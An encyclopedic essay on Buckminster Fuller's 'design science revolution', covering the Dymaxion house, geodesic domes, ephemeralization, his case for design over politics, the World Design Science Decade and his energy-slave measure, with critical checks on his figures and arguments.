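# Buckminster Fuller's design science revolution as an alternative to politics

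## Who Fuller was and what he meant by design science

Richard Buckminster Fuller (1895–1983) was an American designer, inventor and writer best known for the geodesic dome, a light, rounded building framed in triangles. He believed that better-designed tools, buildings and supply systems could give everyone on Earth a high standard of living, and that this would end poverty and war where political reform could not. He called this design work "design science" and the peaceful change in living conditions he expected from it the "design science revolution". He worked on the idea from 1927 until his death, and meant most of what he built to demonstrate it.

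### From the Navy to the dome

Fuller traced design science to the United States Navy, in which he served during the First World War. According to *Buckminster Fuller as Captain of Spaceship Earth* (Anker 2007), he offered the Navy his family's boat for coastal patrol on condition that he command it, and by July 1916 he was fitting it out to patrol the coast of Maine. In the summer of 1918 he took a ten-week crash course for reserve officers at the Naval Academy in Annapolis, then worked on convoy communications until the war ended. The guide to his papers in the Online Archive of California says the training lasted a year, but Anker dates the course more precisely. Fuller's service taught him to think about how to get the most out of a vessel with limited capacity, and he later said that the patrol boat had taught him to do more with less.

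After the war, Fuller helped run a company that built houses from a new kind of fibre block. It put up 240 houses, according to Time's 1964 cover story *The Dymaxion American*, and its directors dismissed him in 1927. Fuller dated his life's work from that year. In *Critical Path* (1981), he says he resolved to find out what a penniless, unknown individual could do for all humanity that great nations and corporations could not.

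His first answer was the Dymaxion house, whose name a department store's copywriters made from "dynamic", "maximum" and "ion". Its rooms hung from a central mast, so most of the structure worked in tension, like a suspension bridge, instead of in compression, like a brick wall. Modern alloys are far stronger for their weight in tension than masonry is in compression, so a hanging house could be very light. Fuller later put its weight at 3 tons, 3 per cent of that of a conventional family house. Factories would stamp out the parts, an aircraft would deliver them, and the owner would pay about $1,500 at 1928 prices. A device he called a fog gun would give a ten-minute bath from a quart of water, so the house would not need to be connected to the mains. In 1928 the house existed only as a scale model, and it never reached mass production. As Time pointed out, it called for alloys, plastics and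 photoelectric cells that nobody yet made.

The builder of a geodesic dome joins struts of a few calculated lengths into triangles, forming a strong, light shell that needs no interior supports. According to Anker, students at the Institute of Design in Chicago put up the first one in the summer of 1949, though Fuller's own list dates a prototype to 1947. The dome appealed to Fuller largely because of its geometry. A sphere of diameter D has a surface of πD² and a volume of πD³/6, or 6/D units of surface for each unit of volume. Doubling the diameter therefore halves the surface through which a given volume of air can lose heat. Fuller extended this argument to a dome two miles across over midtown Manhattan. Its surface would be one eighty-fourth of that of the buildings beneath it, so he reasoned that it would cut their heating and cooling needs by a factor of 84. That follows only if the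 dome's skin insulates as well as the buildings' walls and leaks no more air, which he does not show.

Companies and governments, including the American armed forces, bought many domes. By about 1983 Fuller counted more than 300,000, over 100,000 of them in children's playgrounds. The dome brought him invitations to architecture schools, and from 1959 he held a research professorship at Southern Illinois University in Carbondale, where he and John McHale later ran his programme for the world's architecture students.

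### Comprehensive, anticipatory, design, science

Fuller's full name for design science was "comprehensive anticipatory design science". He chose each word for a reason and explained them in talks, interviews and letters, several of which appear in the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Fuller on Design Science*.

Fuller used "comprehensive" to mean the opposite of specialized. He argued that a designer who defines a problem too narrowly leaves out some factor that will later spoil the solution. In *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* (1969), he therefore advised starting with the largest possible system, which for him was the universe. The designer splits it in two, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats, as in Twenty Questions. Ten splits are enough to pick one possibility out of 1,024. The method depends on knowing which half to discard, which is most of the difficulty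 with a question such as how to house a country. "Comprehensive" also had a more practical meaning. Fuller wrote to the Indian diplomat Karan Singh that design science covers the means of producing, installing, servicing, removing and replacing a thing as well as the thing itself. Designing a house in this sense also means designing the factory that makes it and the service that eventually takes it away.

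Fuller traced the "anticipatory" part of design science to seafaring. On land, he said, a man can stop after eight hours' work, but a ship needs attention day and night. Sailors who came home knew how many had not, so they learned to think ahead. He thought a competent forecast could reach about twenty-five years, roughly the time industry takes to scrap its tools and melt them down for new ones. He believed that every kind of invention has its own delay between conception and everyday use. In *Livingry*, a Buckminster Fuller Institute text from about 1983, he put the delay at two years in electronics, five in aeronautics, ten in cars and fifty to seventy-five in the single-family house. He concluded that designers should have prototypes ready long before anyone wanted them, because society would adopt them only in an emergency. He also used this argument to answer critics who called his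 inventions failures. By his own figures, however, a house conceived in 1927 should have reached everyday use between 1977 and 2002, and no industry of air-delivered houses appeared.

Fuller used "design" to mean anything a person does deliberately, as opposed to what happens to them. By that definition, a constitution is as much a design as a bridge. In practice, he reserved the word for physical things and systems, because he wanted to change people's surroundings rather than the people themselves.

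Fuller borrowed his definition of "science" from the British astrophysicist Arthur Eddington, who called it the earnest attempt to set in order the facts of experience. Fuller wanted this ordering to produce general principles, meaning rules that hold without exception. He illustrated the step from experience to principle with a story about a man in a wood who climbs onto a fallen tree and finds that, as it tips under him, its far end lifts a much bigger tree. The man thinks the trunk is magic and drags it home. Much later, somebody notices that any stout trunk will do, and from then on people can make levers on purpose, and in time gears and pulleys.

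Together, the four words describe deliberately applying scientific principles to design so as to meet everyone's needs, considering the whole system and acting well before the need becomes pressing. Fuller's model practitioner was Leonardo da Vinci, who designed fortifications and weapons for the Duke of Milan as well as tools for peaceful work. Researchers in information systems and management now use "design science" differently, to mean a research method in which they build an artefact, often a piece of software, and evaluate it.

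### Livingry

Leonardo's mixed output illustrates the distinction Fuller cared about most, between weaponry and "livingry", a word Fuller coined for all technology that supports human life. His own list of livingry, in the text of about 1983, includes the Dymaxion house, the dome, hanging bookshelves, a twin-hulled rowing boat and an electricity grid joining Alaska to Siberia.

The word "livingry" reflected Fuller's view that the best engineering went into warships, aircraft and rockets, whose makers have to account for every pound of weight. Governments had paid for that work. He estimated that the United States and the Soviet Union had spent more than $6 trillion on arms in thirty years. The building trade had no such discipline. He complained that the housing industry had never employed a scientist to work on plumbing. He wanted aircraft plants to switch to making livingry, and a service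 industry to rent out the houses they made, as telephone companies then rented out telephones.

In 1945 Fuller built a full-scale prototype of a new Dymaxion house from aircraft materials at Beech Aircraft in Wichita, Kansas. Investors, the unions and the aircraft industry were about to put it into production together when, according to Time, the end of the war and changed economic conditions ended the project. Fuller had a working house, but the arrangement for financing and manufacturing it failed.

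### Ephemeralization

Fuller's confidence that livingry could reach everyone rested on a trend that he called ephemeralization: getting more performance from less material, energy and time. A human-powered aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, had crossed the English Channel weighing only 55 pounds. But the example he liked best, and the one by which Carrier, in *Artifacts of Buckminster Fuller*, explains the word, was the communications satellite. In *Critical Path* Fuller set one satellite weighing a quarter of a ton against the 175,000 tons of copper cable that had previously carried messages across the Atlantic. The division is simple:

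175,000 ÷ 0.25 = 700,000

The equipment had become 700,000 times lighter. Fuller said the satellite also carried more messages than the cables, so performance per ton had risen even more. He cites no source for either weight. He also omits the rocket that put the satellite into orbit and the stations on the ground, so the true ratio must be smaller, though it could be much smaller and still be impressive.

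The comparison with cables did favour satellites when they were new. NASA recounts that John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories estimated in the mid-1950s that a satellite could carry 1,000 calls at once. According to *The Twilight of Sovereignty*, the transatlantic cable could carry only 138 as late as 1966.

Engineers then learned to send data as pulses of light along optical fibres, and most of the traffic moved from satellites back to cables. The United Nations' telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), estimates that submarine cables now carry over 99 per cent of intercontinental data. Fuller had described technology as going from wire to wireless and from track to trackless, but in this case it returned to an improved kind of wire, so his example proved a poor forecast.

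It has aged rather well as an illustration of ephemeralization. At the standard digital rate of 64,000 bits per second for a telephone call, 138 conversations come to about 9 million bits per second. A new transatlantic fibre cable can carry more than 100 trillion, over ten million times as much. It would have to be ten million times as heavy as the copper cable to carry no more per ton. Fuller was wrong about which technology would win, but performance for a given weight improved even more than he had claimed.

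### Malthus and the technocrats

Fuller used the satellite to argue against Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population, left unchecked, grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) while food supply grows at best arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), so people go hungry. Fuller said Malthus reached this conclusion in 1800 from the first complete inventory of the world's vital and economic statistics, which the East India Company had gathered. This is doubtful, because Malthus had already published the argument in 1798, years before he taught at the Company's college. But Fuller was right that the argument had enormous influence, and he blamed it for the assumption, which he thought capitalists and communists shared, that there could never be enough for both sides.

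Invention & Technology's *Who Was Buckminster Fuller, Anyway?* traces his doubts to the Navy, where he first encountered refrigeration, radio and improved alloys. He eventually worked out a reply that starts with metals. Industry reuses metal by melting down old machines to make new ones, and he told Singh that the same metal does more work each time. The number of people a stock of metal can serve is the size of the stock, multiplied by the service from each ton, divided by the service each person needs. If the service from each ton keeps rising faster than population and needs do, a fixed stock can support a growing population at a rising standard of living.

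This is a good answer for telephones and roofs, but a weaker one for food, which was Malthus's subject. The equipment that carries a message can lose nearly all its weight without changing the message, but a person still needs about as many calories as in 1798. Better design can raise crop yields and keep harvests from rotting, and those gains have been large, but far smaller than 700,000 to one.

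Fuller also drew on people who shared his faith in engineering. Anker finds in Fuller's early work the Progressive Era belief, associated with Henry Ford and the management theorist Frederick W. Taylor, that a scientific and managerial elite could use machines to free humanity from want. In the 1930s that belief took a political form in the technocracy movement. Its American followers, led by the engineer Howard Scott, blamed the Depression on the price system. They wanted technical experts to run the economy instead of politicians and businessmen. They also proposed measuring production in units of energy and replacing money with energy certificates. The movement was a national sensation in the winter of 1932–33 and then dwindled.

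Fuller kept the idea of energy accounting all his life. In *Critical Path* he was still predicting that a worldwide electricity grid would lead people to measure the cost of all goods in kilowatt-hours, and that the world's currencies would disappear. He disagreed with the technocrats about how change would happen. They needed engineers to take charge of the economy first, while Fuller thought a designer could start at once, alone, by building a prototype. Anker considers their differences smaller than this suggests, because Fuller went on to imagine a world without politics, directed by designers.

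## Why Fuller thought design should replace political reform

Fuller thought that politics existed to ration scarce resources and that designers could end the scarcity. In his view, electing better leaders or overthrowing bad ones only changes who goes without. He argued this throughout the 1960s, in the essay "The Designers and the Politicians" (1962), in *Utopia or Oblivion* (1969), and in *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth*. He made the argument most fully in his letter to Karan Singh, which the Buckminster Fuller Institute reprints.

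### The argument from scarcity

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every political ideology rests on the assumption that the Earth cannot support everyone in health and comfort. Ideologies differ over the fairest or wisest way to handle the shortage.
2. If there is not enough for both sides, each can survive only at the other's expense. Each must then prepare to win by force, and war comes to look unavoidable.
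3. Thanks to ephemeralization, people now have the knowledge and the resources to support everyone at a higher standard of living than anyone has yet known.
4. The assumption of scarcity is therefore false, and the ideologies that depend on it are obsolete. They are also dangerous, because countries still arm themselves on the strength of them.
5. What remains is to turn possible plenty into actual houses, tools and supplies, and that is work for designers.

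Fuller told Singh that the ideologies were "lethally obsolete". He also compared design science to passive resistance, Gandhi's method against British rule, which any Indian diplomat would have recognized. He wrote that passive resistance gets rid of something bad without bloodshed, and that design science brings about something good, also without bloodshed. He said everyone could win a design revolution, unlike a violent one, which nobody could win.

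In *Operating Manual*, Fuller used the argument to explain the Second World War. In his account, after the crash of 1929, people in each country asked their own leaders to restart an economy that ran worldwide. No leader could plan with the whole world's resources, and each felt bound to protect his own side from the shortage. The most aggressive then went to war. This explanation fits part of the history, because Hitler did argue that Germany needed more land to feed its people. But the argument does not explain the American Civil War, which began over slavery, a dispute that more food would not have settled.

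Fuller was wrong that every ideology assumes scarcity. He portrayed Karl Marx as accepting Malthus's claim that population outgrows the food supply, and as concluding that the workers should survive because they made everything. Marx in fact attacked Malthus and expected communism to bring abundance. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that promised abundance within twenty years, and American politicians promised much the same from capitalism. Both governments kept building nuclear weapons. They disagreed about who should own the factories and who should hold power, and abundance would not have ended that disagreement.

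Fuller also criticizes economists. In the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Dymaxion House Ford Museum*, he complains that every book on economics starts from a fundamental scarcity of life support. Economists usually use "scarcity" in a weaker sense, to mean that people who use a resource for one thing give up using it for another. That remains true when everyone has enough to eat, because a city must still decide whether a piece of land becomes a school or a park.

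Fuller's claim that the world could support everyone is more plausible. By his figures, the share of humanity living in reasonable health and comfort rose from under 1 per cent in 1900 to 44 per cent in 1969, even though the amount of metal per person fell. He cites no source for these figures, but living standards did rise greatly over those years while the population more than doubled.

He also tried to prove from physics that wealth can only grow. He defined wealth as how many days ahead a society can sustain a given number of people, and said it consists of energy and know-how. He reasoned that neither can shrink, because nobody can destroy energy and every experiment teaches people something. The proof fails because energy that has spread out as waste heat still exists but can do little useful work. But his optimism about energy does not depend on this proof. The Sun delivers several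 thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use. Fuller wanted industry to run on sunlight, wind, water and tides, and to keep fossil fuels for building the new machinery, much as a driver uses the battery only to start the car.

Fuller wrote that there could be ample for all only if countries completely removed their "sovereign fences". The chemical elements that industry needs occur unevenly around the planet, so he thought an industrial system had to span the whole of it. This requirement to abolish national sovereignty conflicts with the rest of his argument, because it would itself be a huge political reform that designers could not achieve by building prototypes.

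One of Fuller's own examples also counts against the idea that only design work remains. In the 1960s engineers already knew how to remove fumes from smoke and salt from seawater, but officials said it cost too much. Legislators would pass a law against some form of pollution and then, a year later, decline to fund its enforcement. The same governments spent many times as much in wartime. Fuller blamed politicians' and bankers' ignorance of what wealth is, and he may have been right, but the designers in his example had done their part, and governments still had to decide to pay. Better design makes that decision easier. Desalination has become much cheaper since then, and Israel now gets most of its tap water from desalination plants that its government commissioned.

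### Reforming the environment instead of people

Fuller also preferred design because he had a low opinion of persuasion. In a list of "self-disciplines" that Spaziopress' *Architecture in the Age of Radio* credits to a 1972 Playboy interview, he resolved to reform the environment and never to try to change people's customs or opinions. He had already told The New Yorker, for Calvin Tomkins's profile of him in January 1966, that reforming man was "much too difficult" and that he preferred to alter the environment so as "to get man moving in preferred directions". Afflictor's *The World Finds Itself Again Passing Through A Fullerian Moment* gives the remark in an extract from an essay by Samanth Subramanian. The remark leaves open who chooses the directions, but in a speech at NASA that June Fuller set a limit, saying that the new surroundings should protect society from the individual's initiatives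 and the individual from society's pursuit of the general good.

Fuller thought persuasion failed because adults act from "conditioned reflexes", habits of mind acquired over centuries of real shortage. He therefore aimed his designs at children not yet born, who would not have picked up these habits. An artifact can also work on adults, because it changes which course of action is cheapest or least trouble. People then change their behavior for their own reasons, without first being persuaded. A dome over Manhattan, if it worked, would save fuel even if nobody agreed to turn down the heating.

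Fuller gave an example from his own life of how air travel and car hire had changed his behaviour without changing his politics. He had owned fifty-four cars. As he flew more, he began leaving them at airports and seldom got back to them, so he started to rent a car wherever he landed and decided never to buy another. He insisted that he did this because owning things had become a nuisance, and not because he had been converted to a doctrine about property, such as that of Henry George, the American economist who wanted to tax away the rent of land.

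The example shows how the mechanism works and how much it depends on circumstances. Renting suited Fuller, who travelled constantly, but most American households went on owning cars. Fuller could also make the decision alone, whereas building something as large as a dome over a town requires persuading the people who live there. In 1979 the town of Winooski, Vermont, decided to build such a dome to cope with the cold and the rising price of fuel. Critics attacked its cost and appearance throughout the following summer, and by the end of 1980 opinion had turned against it.

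Fuller did not keep strictly to his own rule never to promote his ideas, either. Anker describes a decade-long lecture tour, for which Fuller charged $1,500 a talk plus travel in 1964. Universities invited him, which is a fair defense, but he used the lectures to try to change students' minds.

### Individuals acting unasked

At Harvard in February 1962, Fuller explained why designers had to move first. As Gruen reported in *Architects Should Solve Problems Of Human Survival, Fuller Claims*, he said that science sets the pace for technology, technology for industry, industry for economics, and economics for politics. He therefore compared asking political leaders for change to asking a cow's tail to redesign the cow. But politics also influences technology. Governments had paid for the military engineering that Fuller admired.

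That June, in Darmstadt, Germany, Fuller was gentler about political leaders. Stars and Stripes, the American military newspaper, reported his view that the world was wrong to expect its leaders to get it out of trouble. He thought people should not condemn leaders for failing at long-term problems, because they hold office briefly and can work only on problems that fit their terms. An American president normally has eight years at most, while Fuller thought a designer could plan for twenty-five.

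Fuller wanted individuals, above all architecture students, to take on long-term problems. Architects already combined art, science and technology, and planners could at least look at all of Philadelphia instead of one house. But they waited for clients. A client pays for what he thinks customers will accept, so the customers with the least understanding limit the design. Fuller advised architects, planners and engineers to choose the problem themselves and start work without anyone's authority. To prepare students for this, he proposed at Harvard that universities give them more time to chart the world's resources.

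Fuller gave the same advice to a ten-year-old boy who wrote to ask whether he was a "doer". According to Pax on Both Houses' *Buckminster Bucky Fullers Wikiquotes* (2013), Fuller replied in February 1970 that the things to do are those that need doing and no one else seems to have noticed. He added that people who work this way find out who they really are beneath the behaviour others have pressed on them.

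Designers working without clients would still need an income. Fuller believed that nobody should have to earn a living, and he proposed giving everyone who lost a job a lifelong fellowship to do research or just think. Until such fellowships existed, his designers would have to rely on luck, as he said he did. He wrote that his family's needs were met by apparent chance and always "in the nick of time".

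Tomkins summarized the plan as a technological revolution, independent of politics, in which "comprehensive designers" would coordinate the world's resources for everyone's benefit. Tunguz, in *Forty Seven Year Prediction*, sees the founders of technology companies as the people who fulfilled this plan. These founders do act without waiting for permission, but they must sell what they make or find investors who expect them to. Fuller's designers were supposed to serve people with no money as well.

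### Politicians and the computer

Fuller thought politicians would still exist, but according to Anker, *Utopia or Oblivion* left them "secondary housekeeping tasks". In 1967 he forecast that politics would be obsolete by 2000. He thought students who went into politics were wasting their time, and he wanted Vietnam War protesters to give up "mere political agitation" and join the design revolution.

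Hostile governments would still have to accept a common plan, and Fuller believed computers would make that possible. A leader who gives way to a rival looks weak, even when the rival is right. Fuller thought the same leader could accept a computer's answer without losing face, because a computer has no side and gains nothing from the answer. He pointed out that airline passengers already sat unconcerned while automatic equipment helped land their planes in fog at night. Once computers had worked out how to use the world's resources to everyone's benefit, he expected politicians to accept the results just as readily.

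Fuller's idea that politicians would yield to a computer has some basis, since legislators sometimes hand a painful choice to an outsider so that nobody has to back down. From 1988 the United States Congress let independent commissions draw up lists of military bases to close. Members could reject a whole list but not alter it, so each could tell angry voters that someone else had made the choice. But Congress had first agreed that some bases should close, just as passengers on a plane landing in fog all want to reach the same runway. A computer can find the best route to a shared goal, but governments that want different things have not given it one. Fuller seems to have expected some resistance, since he also counted on players of his World Game, an exercise in planning the use of resources, to create popular pressure that would make governments yield, which is itself politics.

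Fuller's trust in computers rested on a belief that political questions have correct answers, which people can discover as they discover laws of nature. He called majority rule "semi-democracy" because it lets the larger group dictate to the smaller. In a true democracy, he said, people would establish by patient experiment what nature allows and would acknowledge it unanimously. He demonstrated the method to audiences of several thousand by reading out a series of statements about wealth and promising to drop any that anyone disputed. He reported that nobody ever had. This was weak evidence of unanimity, because people in a large hall may keep quiet for many reasons besides agreement.

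In *No More Secondhand God*, written in 1940, Fuller proposed electronic voting so that citizens could express their will directly. This was a plan to reform politics, and it fits awkwardly with the idea that design makes such reform unnecessary. The plan also dealt with what people want, which experiments on nature cannot settle.

### A world without politicians

Fuller's best-known argument for putting inventions above politics is a thought experiment from "City of the Future", his January 1968 article for Playboy. In a passage that Anker quotes, Fuller said that if all inventions were taken away, half of humanity would die of starvation and disease within six months. If all politicians and ideologies were taken away but the inventions remained, he said, more people would eat and prosper than did in 1968.

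Fuller's claim about inventions is surely true. If anything, half is too low an estimate of how many people would die without them, since "all inventions" includes the plough, the well and the cooking pot. But the fact that people need inventions doesn't show that they can do without politics.

Whether people could do without politicians depends on whether government institutions disappear too. If only the officeholders vanished, while courts, tax offices, police forces and water boards carried on, life might continue much as before for quite a while. Belgium went 541 days without a newly formed federal government in 2010 and 2011, while caretaker ministers, regional governments and civil servants kept the country running. If the institutions vanished too, the power stations would still stand, but nobody would have the authority to collect money for repairing them, settle a dispute over a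 transmission line or decide which towns get water in a drought. Engineers and customers might set up new bodies to do these things, but those bodies would be a small-scale government.

Fuller also compared unlike things. In one case he removed inventions accumulated over thousands of years, and in the other he removed the people currently doing a job. For a fair comparison, he should have removed the inventors and left their inventions in place. Nearly everyone would still be eating six months later, but nobody would conclude that the world can do without inventors. Alternatively, he could have compared physical inventions with political ones, such as courts, contracts and public health laws. His own broad definition of design includes both kinds, so removing "all inventions" would also remove government.

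Fuller had good examples of useful politics. In *Operating Manual* he credited the American labour movement with winning the wages that let workers buy factory goods, and he said that mass production could not exist without mass consumption. He gave even more credit to the GI Bill, the law Congress passed in 1944 that paid for soldiers returning from the Second World War to study. In his view, it opened the greatest prosperity humanity had ever known.

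## The World Design Science Decade and the inventory of world resources

Fuller wanted universities to do the work that he thought politicians could not. In July 1961, he spoke at the London congress of the International Union of Architects (UIA), a federation of national architects' organizations. He asked the UIA to encourage the world's architecture schools to spend ten years designing ways to make the world's resources serve everyone, even though the amount of metal per person was falling. By his estimate, those resources then served 40 per cent of humanity. He called the programme the World Design Science Decade, and it was to run from 1965 to 1975. The Buckminster Fuller Institute (2023) places the proposal at the UIA's seventh congress, but London was the sixth.

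By 1965 Fuller had raised his figure for the share of humanity served by the world's resources to 44 per cent, and he described the task as tripling what the world got from each pound of material, kilowatt and hour of work. Serving everyone with the same resources would take an increase by a factor of 100 ÷ 44, or about 2.3, so tripling would have left a margin of about a third for population growth and better living. World population grew by more than a fifth over the Decade, which would have used up most of that margin and left far too little for the standard of living that Fuller had promised everyone.

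### Students and the five phases

Fuller said he chose architecture students because they could see both near and far. In remarks that the British magazine *Architectural Design* (AD, 1965) printed that October, he called them "realistically idealistic", whereas he considered industrial corporations too near-sighted and scientists usually "infinitely far-sighted". Students also had no clients to wait for.

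Fuller also thought the work was urgent. He expected arms manufacturers to move into housing, and he feared they would copy the building trade's existing products without asking what a house needs to do. He wanted designers to settle that question first, and students had the time for it. But students had no money or factories, and they left after a few years.

McHale set out the programme in Document 4 of the Decade's publications. It had five phases of two years each:

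| Phase | Name | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | World literacy re world problems | Teach the public what the world has and needs, with exhibitions and teaching devices |
| 2 | Prime movers and prime metals | Get more from engines, other sources of power and the main industrial metals |
| 3 | Tool evolution | Study and improve tools, from language to automatic machinery |
| 4 | The service industries | Study how cities and networks provide services |
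| 5 | The evoluting contact products | Design, build and test the things people touch, such as telephones, bathrooms and houses |

Houses came last because McHale, like Fuller, saw a house as the end of a service network, much as a telephone is. The order made engineering sense, but it asked a lot of students. An architecture course commonly lasts about five years, so someone who started in 1965 would graduate during Phase 3 without having designed a house for the programme.

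The phases did contain practical material. For Phase 3, McHale described a computer program for designing warships and gave an estimate that it could cut the design work for an eight-storey steel building from the usual 8,800 man-hours and 61 weeks to 1,700 man-hours and five and a half weeks.

### McHale and the six documents

John McHale, an artist, edited the series. He was a leading member of the Independent Group, a circle of British artists and critics interested in advertising and mass-produced goods. Sorkin (2008) recalls in *Bucky lives!* that Reyner Banham, a critic in the group, called McHale the "Father of Pop". McHale had followed Fuller's work since the 1950s and joined him at Carbondale in the 1960s.

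Document 1 of *World design science decade, 1965-1975* (Fuller and McHale, 1963), the first in the series, is an inventory of world resources, human trends and needs. It also contains some of Fuller's philosophy. The Whole Earth Catalog (1968), a mail-order guide to tools and books, was inspired by Fuller's ideas and printed a passage from this philosophy about roads. Fuller noticed that in the 1920s the authorities responded to car accidents by trying to reform drivers with warning signs and more traffic police. He preferred to divide the lanes, carry crossing roads over one another, bank the curves and install automatic lights.

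This is one of Fuller's best examples, because engineers did build such roads, and motorways have fewer deaths per mile than ordinary roads. But governments also cut deaths by reforming drivers, making them wear seat belts and stop driving drunk.

Fuller's Document 2, *The Design Initiative* (1964), ended with a checklist of everything a dwelling must provide. In his Document 3, *Comprehensive Thinking* (1965), he predicted that the space programme would produce the first "scientific dwelling". Astronauts on long flights would need a machine, weighing about 300 pounds, to recycle their air, water and waste. He estimated that the prototype would cost around $7 billion and mass-produced copies $2 a pound, or $600 each. A family with one could live comfortably far from any sewer or power line. Fuller did not explain why such a complicated machine would be so cheap, and nobody has yet installed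 one in an ordinary house.

McHale wrote Document 4, *The Ten Year Program* (1965). Two more documents followed in 1967: Fuller's *Comprehensive Design Strategy* and McHale's *The Ecological Context*, which covers energy and materials. *Comprehensive Design Strategy* recommends fourteen subjects for students of design science, among them game theory, meteorology, biology and production engineering. The list includes political geography but no economics, law or government. McHale's volume was the basis of a 1969 book, which Sorkin singles out as lucid and still worth reading.

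AD thought the checklist in Document 2 was valuable but complained that its language defeated its purpose. McHale replied that existing languages suited a fixed, "noun-centred" view of the world, so Fuller had to borrow terms from many fields to describe a changing one. That may justify difficult language in philosophy, but the first phase of the programme was supposed to teach the public. The documents were reasonably priced. In 1968 students could buy all six for $10.50, and the Whole Earth Catalog extended the offer to "informal" students.

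### What the inventory counted

Fuller realized that students could not assemble a world inventory by themselves, so he and McHale compiled one in time for the UIA's 1963 congress. They relied heavily on published figures. For Document 4, McHale took the number of computers per million workers in each country from New Scientist, and the number of international conferences from a popular history and a Library of Congress list. In Document 6, he covered the needs of a single person, using figures from an aerospace company's work on spacecraft that listed a daily requirement of 7 pounds of water and 1.3 pounds of dried food for a 160-pound man.

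The housing figures show how useful the inventory could be. McHale quoted an estimate that more than 900 million people in Africa, Asia and Latin America lacked proper housing. Ending the shortage in thirty years would require building nearly 22 million dwellings a year, and almost 28 million by 1975. At five people to a dwelling, the shortage itself was 180 million dwellings, or 6 million a year. The other 16 million a year were needed to house a growing population and replace houses expected to last only about 25 years, so making houses last longer would have reduced the task considerably. In his checklist, Fuller instead assumed that each model would be obsolete in ten to fifteen years, when the service company would take it back and reuse the materials. His factories would therefore have had to produce far more houses, though much lighter ones.

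McHale also compared the prices of weapons and livingry. One naval weapons plant cost about $104.6 million, enough for 26 hospitals of 160 beds at $4 million each. However, a government could already buy such hospitals without any new design.

### Energy slaves

To decide how many people the world's resources "served", Fuller measured mechanical energy. His unit was the energy slave, the yearly work of one human being. According to PBS's *Energy Consumption*, he based it on a hard-working man who does 150,000 foot-pounds of work a day, 250 days a year. (A foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot.) A year's work is then:

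150,000 × 250 = 37,500,000 foot-pounds

That is about 14 kilowatt-hours, which a 100-watt light bulb uses in six days. For 1950, as Rawes (2018), in *Insecure Predictions*, reports, Fuller divided the world's energy slaves by its population:

85.5 billion ÷ 2.25 billion = 38 energy slaves per person

He counted only useful work, on the assumption that machines wasted about 96 per cent of the energy supplied to them.

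In a talk published by the Buckminster Fuller Institute, Fuller says he took his standard for a comfortable life from the United States in 1940, where he found 39 energy slaves per person, or nearly 200 for a family of five. He judged that about half of them were working towards war and deducted them, which left 100 per family. He called any family with at least 100 a "have" family. By this test 28 per cent of humanity were "haves" in 1951. He extended the curve and forecast 50 per cent between 1970 and 1975, and 100 per cent in 2000.

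The 40 per cent that Fuller gave the UIA in 1961 probably came from this forecast rather than a new count. A straight line from 28 per cent in 1951 to 50 per cent in 1970 passes through 39.6 per cent in 1961 and 44.2 per cent in 1965, almost exactly the figures he used in those years. His totals also fit together poorly, since they imply that the average person in 1950 used about as much energy as the average American had in 1940. That cannot be right, so he must have changed his method or misremembered a number.

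Taken at face value, the figures also suggest that the shortage was due more to unequal distribution than to design. Thirty-eight energy slaves per person make 190 for a family of five, or 95 after deducting half for war. In 1950 the world therefore already produced almost enough energy to make every family a "have" family, if it had been shared equally. Fuller could fairly answer that a power station in Ohio is no use to a village in India without a way to send the electricity there, but even with one, someone would have had to persuade people in Ohio to share it.

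Energy use is also a poor measure of how well people live. A family that insulates its house stays just as warm with less heat, but by Fuller's measure it has lost some of its energy slaves. The measure therefore penalizes ephemeralization, which he wanted designers to achieve. It still works roughly for comparing countries, because people who have very little energy are nearly always poor. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, credits high energy use with raising the average quality of life for most of the world's population, but also connects it with environmental damage and worrying inequality, which a count of energy slaves leaves out.

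The name raises a different objection. On one of his maps Fuller drew each unit of energy as a small human figure, and in a 1973 reprint the figures were black. Rawes finds this disturbing in a country that had enslaved Black people, and argues that it makes enslaved people interchangeable with machines. Fuller meant the opposite, since he welcomed machines for doing away with the inhumane use of people as muscle. He noted that the United States in 1810 had about a million families and a million slaves. But his history was too simple. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, saved labour and made slavery more profitable, and abolition took a war and a constitutional amendment.

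### What the architects did

The UIA was friendly at first. Fuller could not attend its 1963 congress in Havana, and Time reported that the UIA agreed to hold a special meeting in Mexico City for his sake. American travel restrictions also kept other architects away from Cuba, so he was probably not the only reason for the meeting. The UIA's Executive Committee also approved a plan for students to prepare exhibits on the world's resources and needs for the 1965 congress in Paris.

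Students from the United States, Britain, France, Australia and elsewhere came to Paris at their own expense and set up the exhibition in the Tuileries Gardens. A group from Nottingham built a sphere 20 feet across with a map of the world on its translucent plastic skin. AD reported interested crowds, but called the exhibition "somewhat of a damp squib" compared with Fuller's expectations. The UIA gave it no official encouragement, and AD described the next step as unclear.

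In 1967 students exhibited again, in Prague, London and Montreal. By 1968 the programme had largely faded, with seven of its ten years left, and the documents had stopped at Phase 2.

At the UIA's own seminars on industrial architecture, participants negotiated resolutions. Negotiation is slow and doesn't build anything, but it shows what participants are willing to support. Fuller instead brought the UIA a programme whose purpose was already settled. The Executive Committee could approve an exhibition without committing any school to ten years of research, and a school could stop without explaining why.

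McHale had little patience with official bodies. In the same issue of AD, he wrote approvingly of a proposed international city of science in Italy that would start by tackling illiteracy. Its promoters complained that relations between governments slowed international agencies down. Yet their own city needed a major political concession from the Italian government, which would have to give up authority over the site.

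### From the Geoscope to the World Game

The Nottingham sphere was a small version of Fuller's Geoscope, a globe that would display world data in lights. He wanted one 200 feet across, with ten million small bulbs connected to a computer. Each bulb would represent about 51 square kilometres of the Earth's surface. An operator could run through centuries of data in minutes to show changes that are normally too slow to notice. Anker describes a version for the United Nations building in New York, on which population growth would spread in red "like a fire".

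Fuller next proposed a flat version, a world map the size of a football field, for the American pavilion at Expo 67, the world's fair in Montreal. Teams would use it to test ways of making the world's resources serve everyone. The American organizers accepted his dome for the building but rejected the map.

In 1969 he tried again with a $22 million World Resources Simulation Center, whose 400-foot-wide dome would also carry computer-driven lights. According to *Buckminster Fuller's World Game and Its Legacy*, he planned it for Southern Illinois University's Edwardsville campus as one of the first in a global network of command centres. Anker says the university ended up with a much smaller centre, designed like a planetarium, with the continents painted on its dome.

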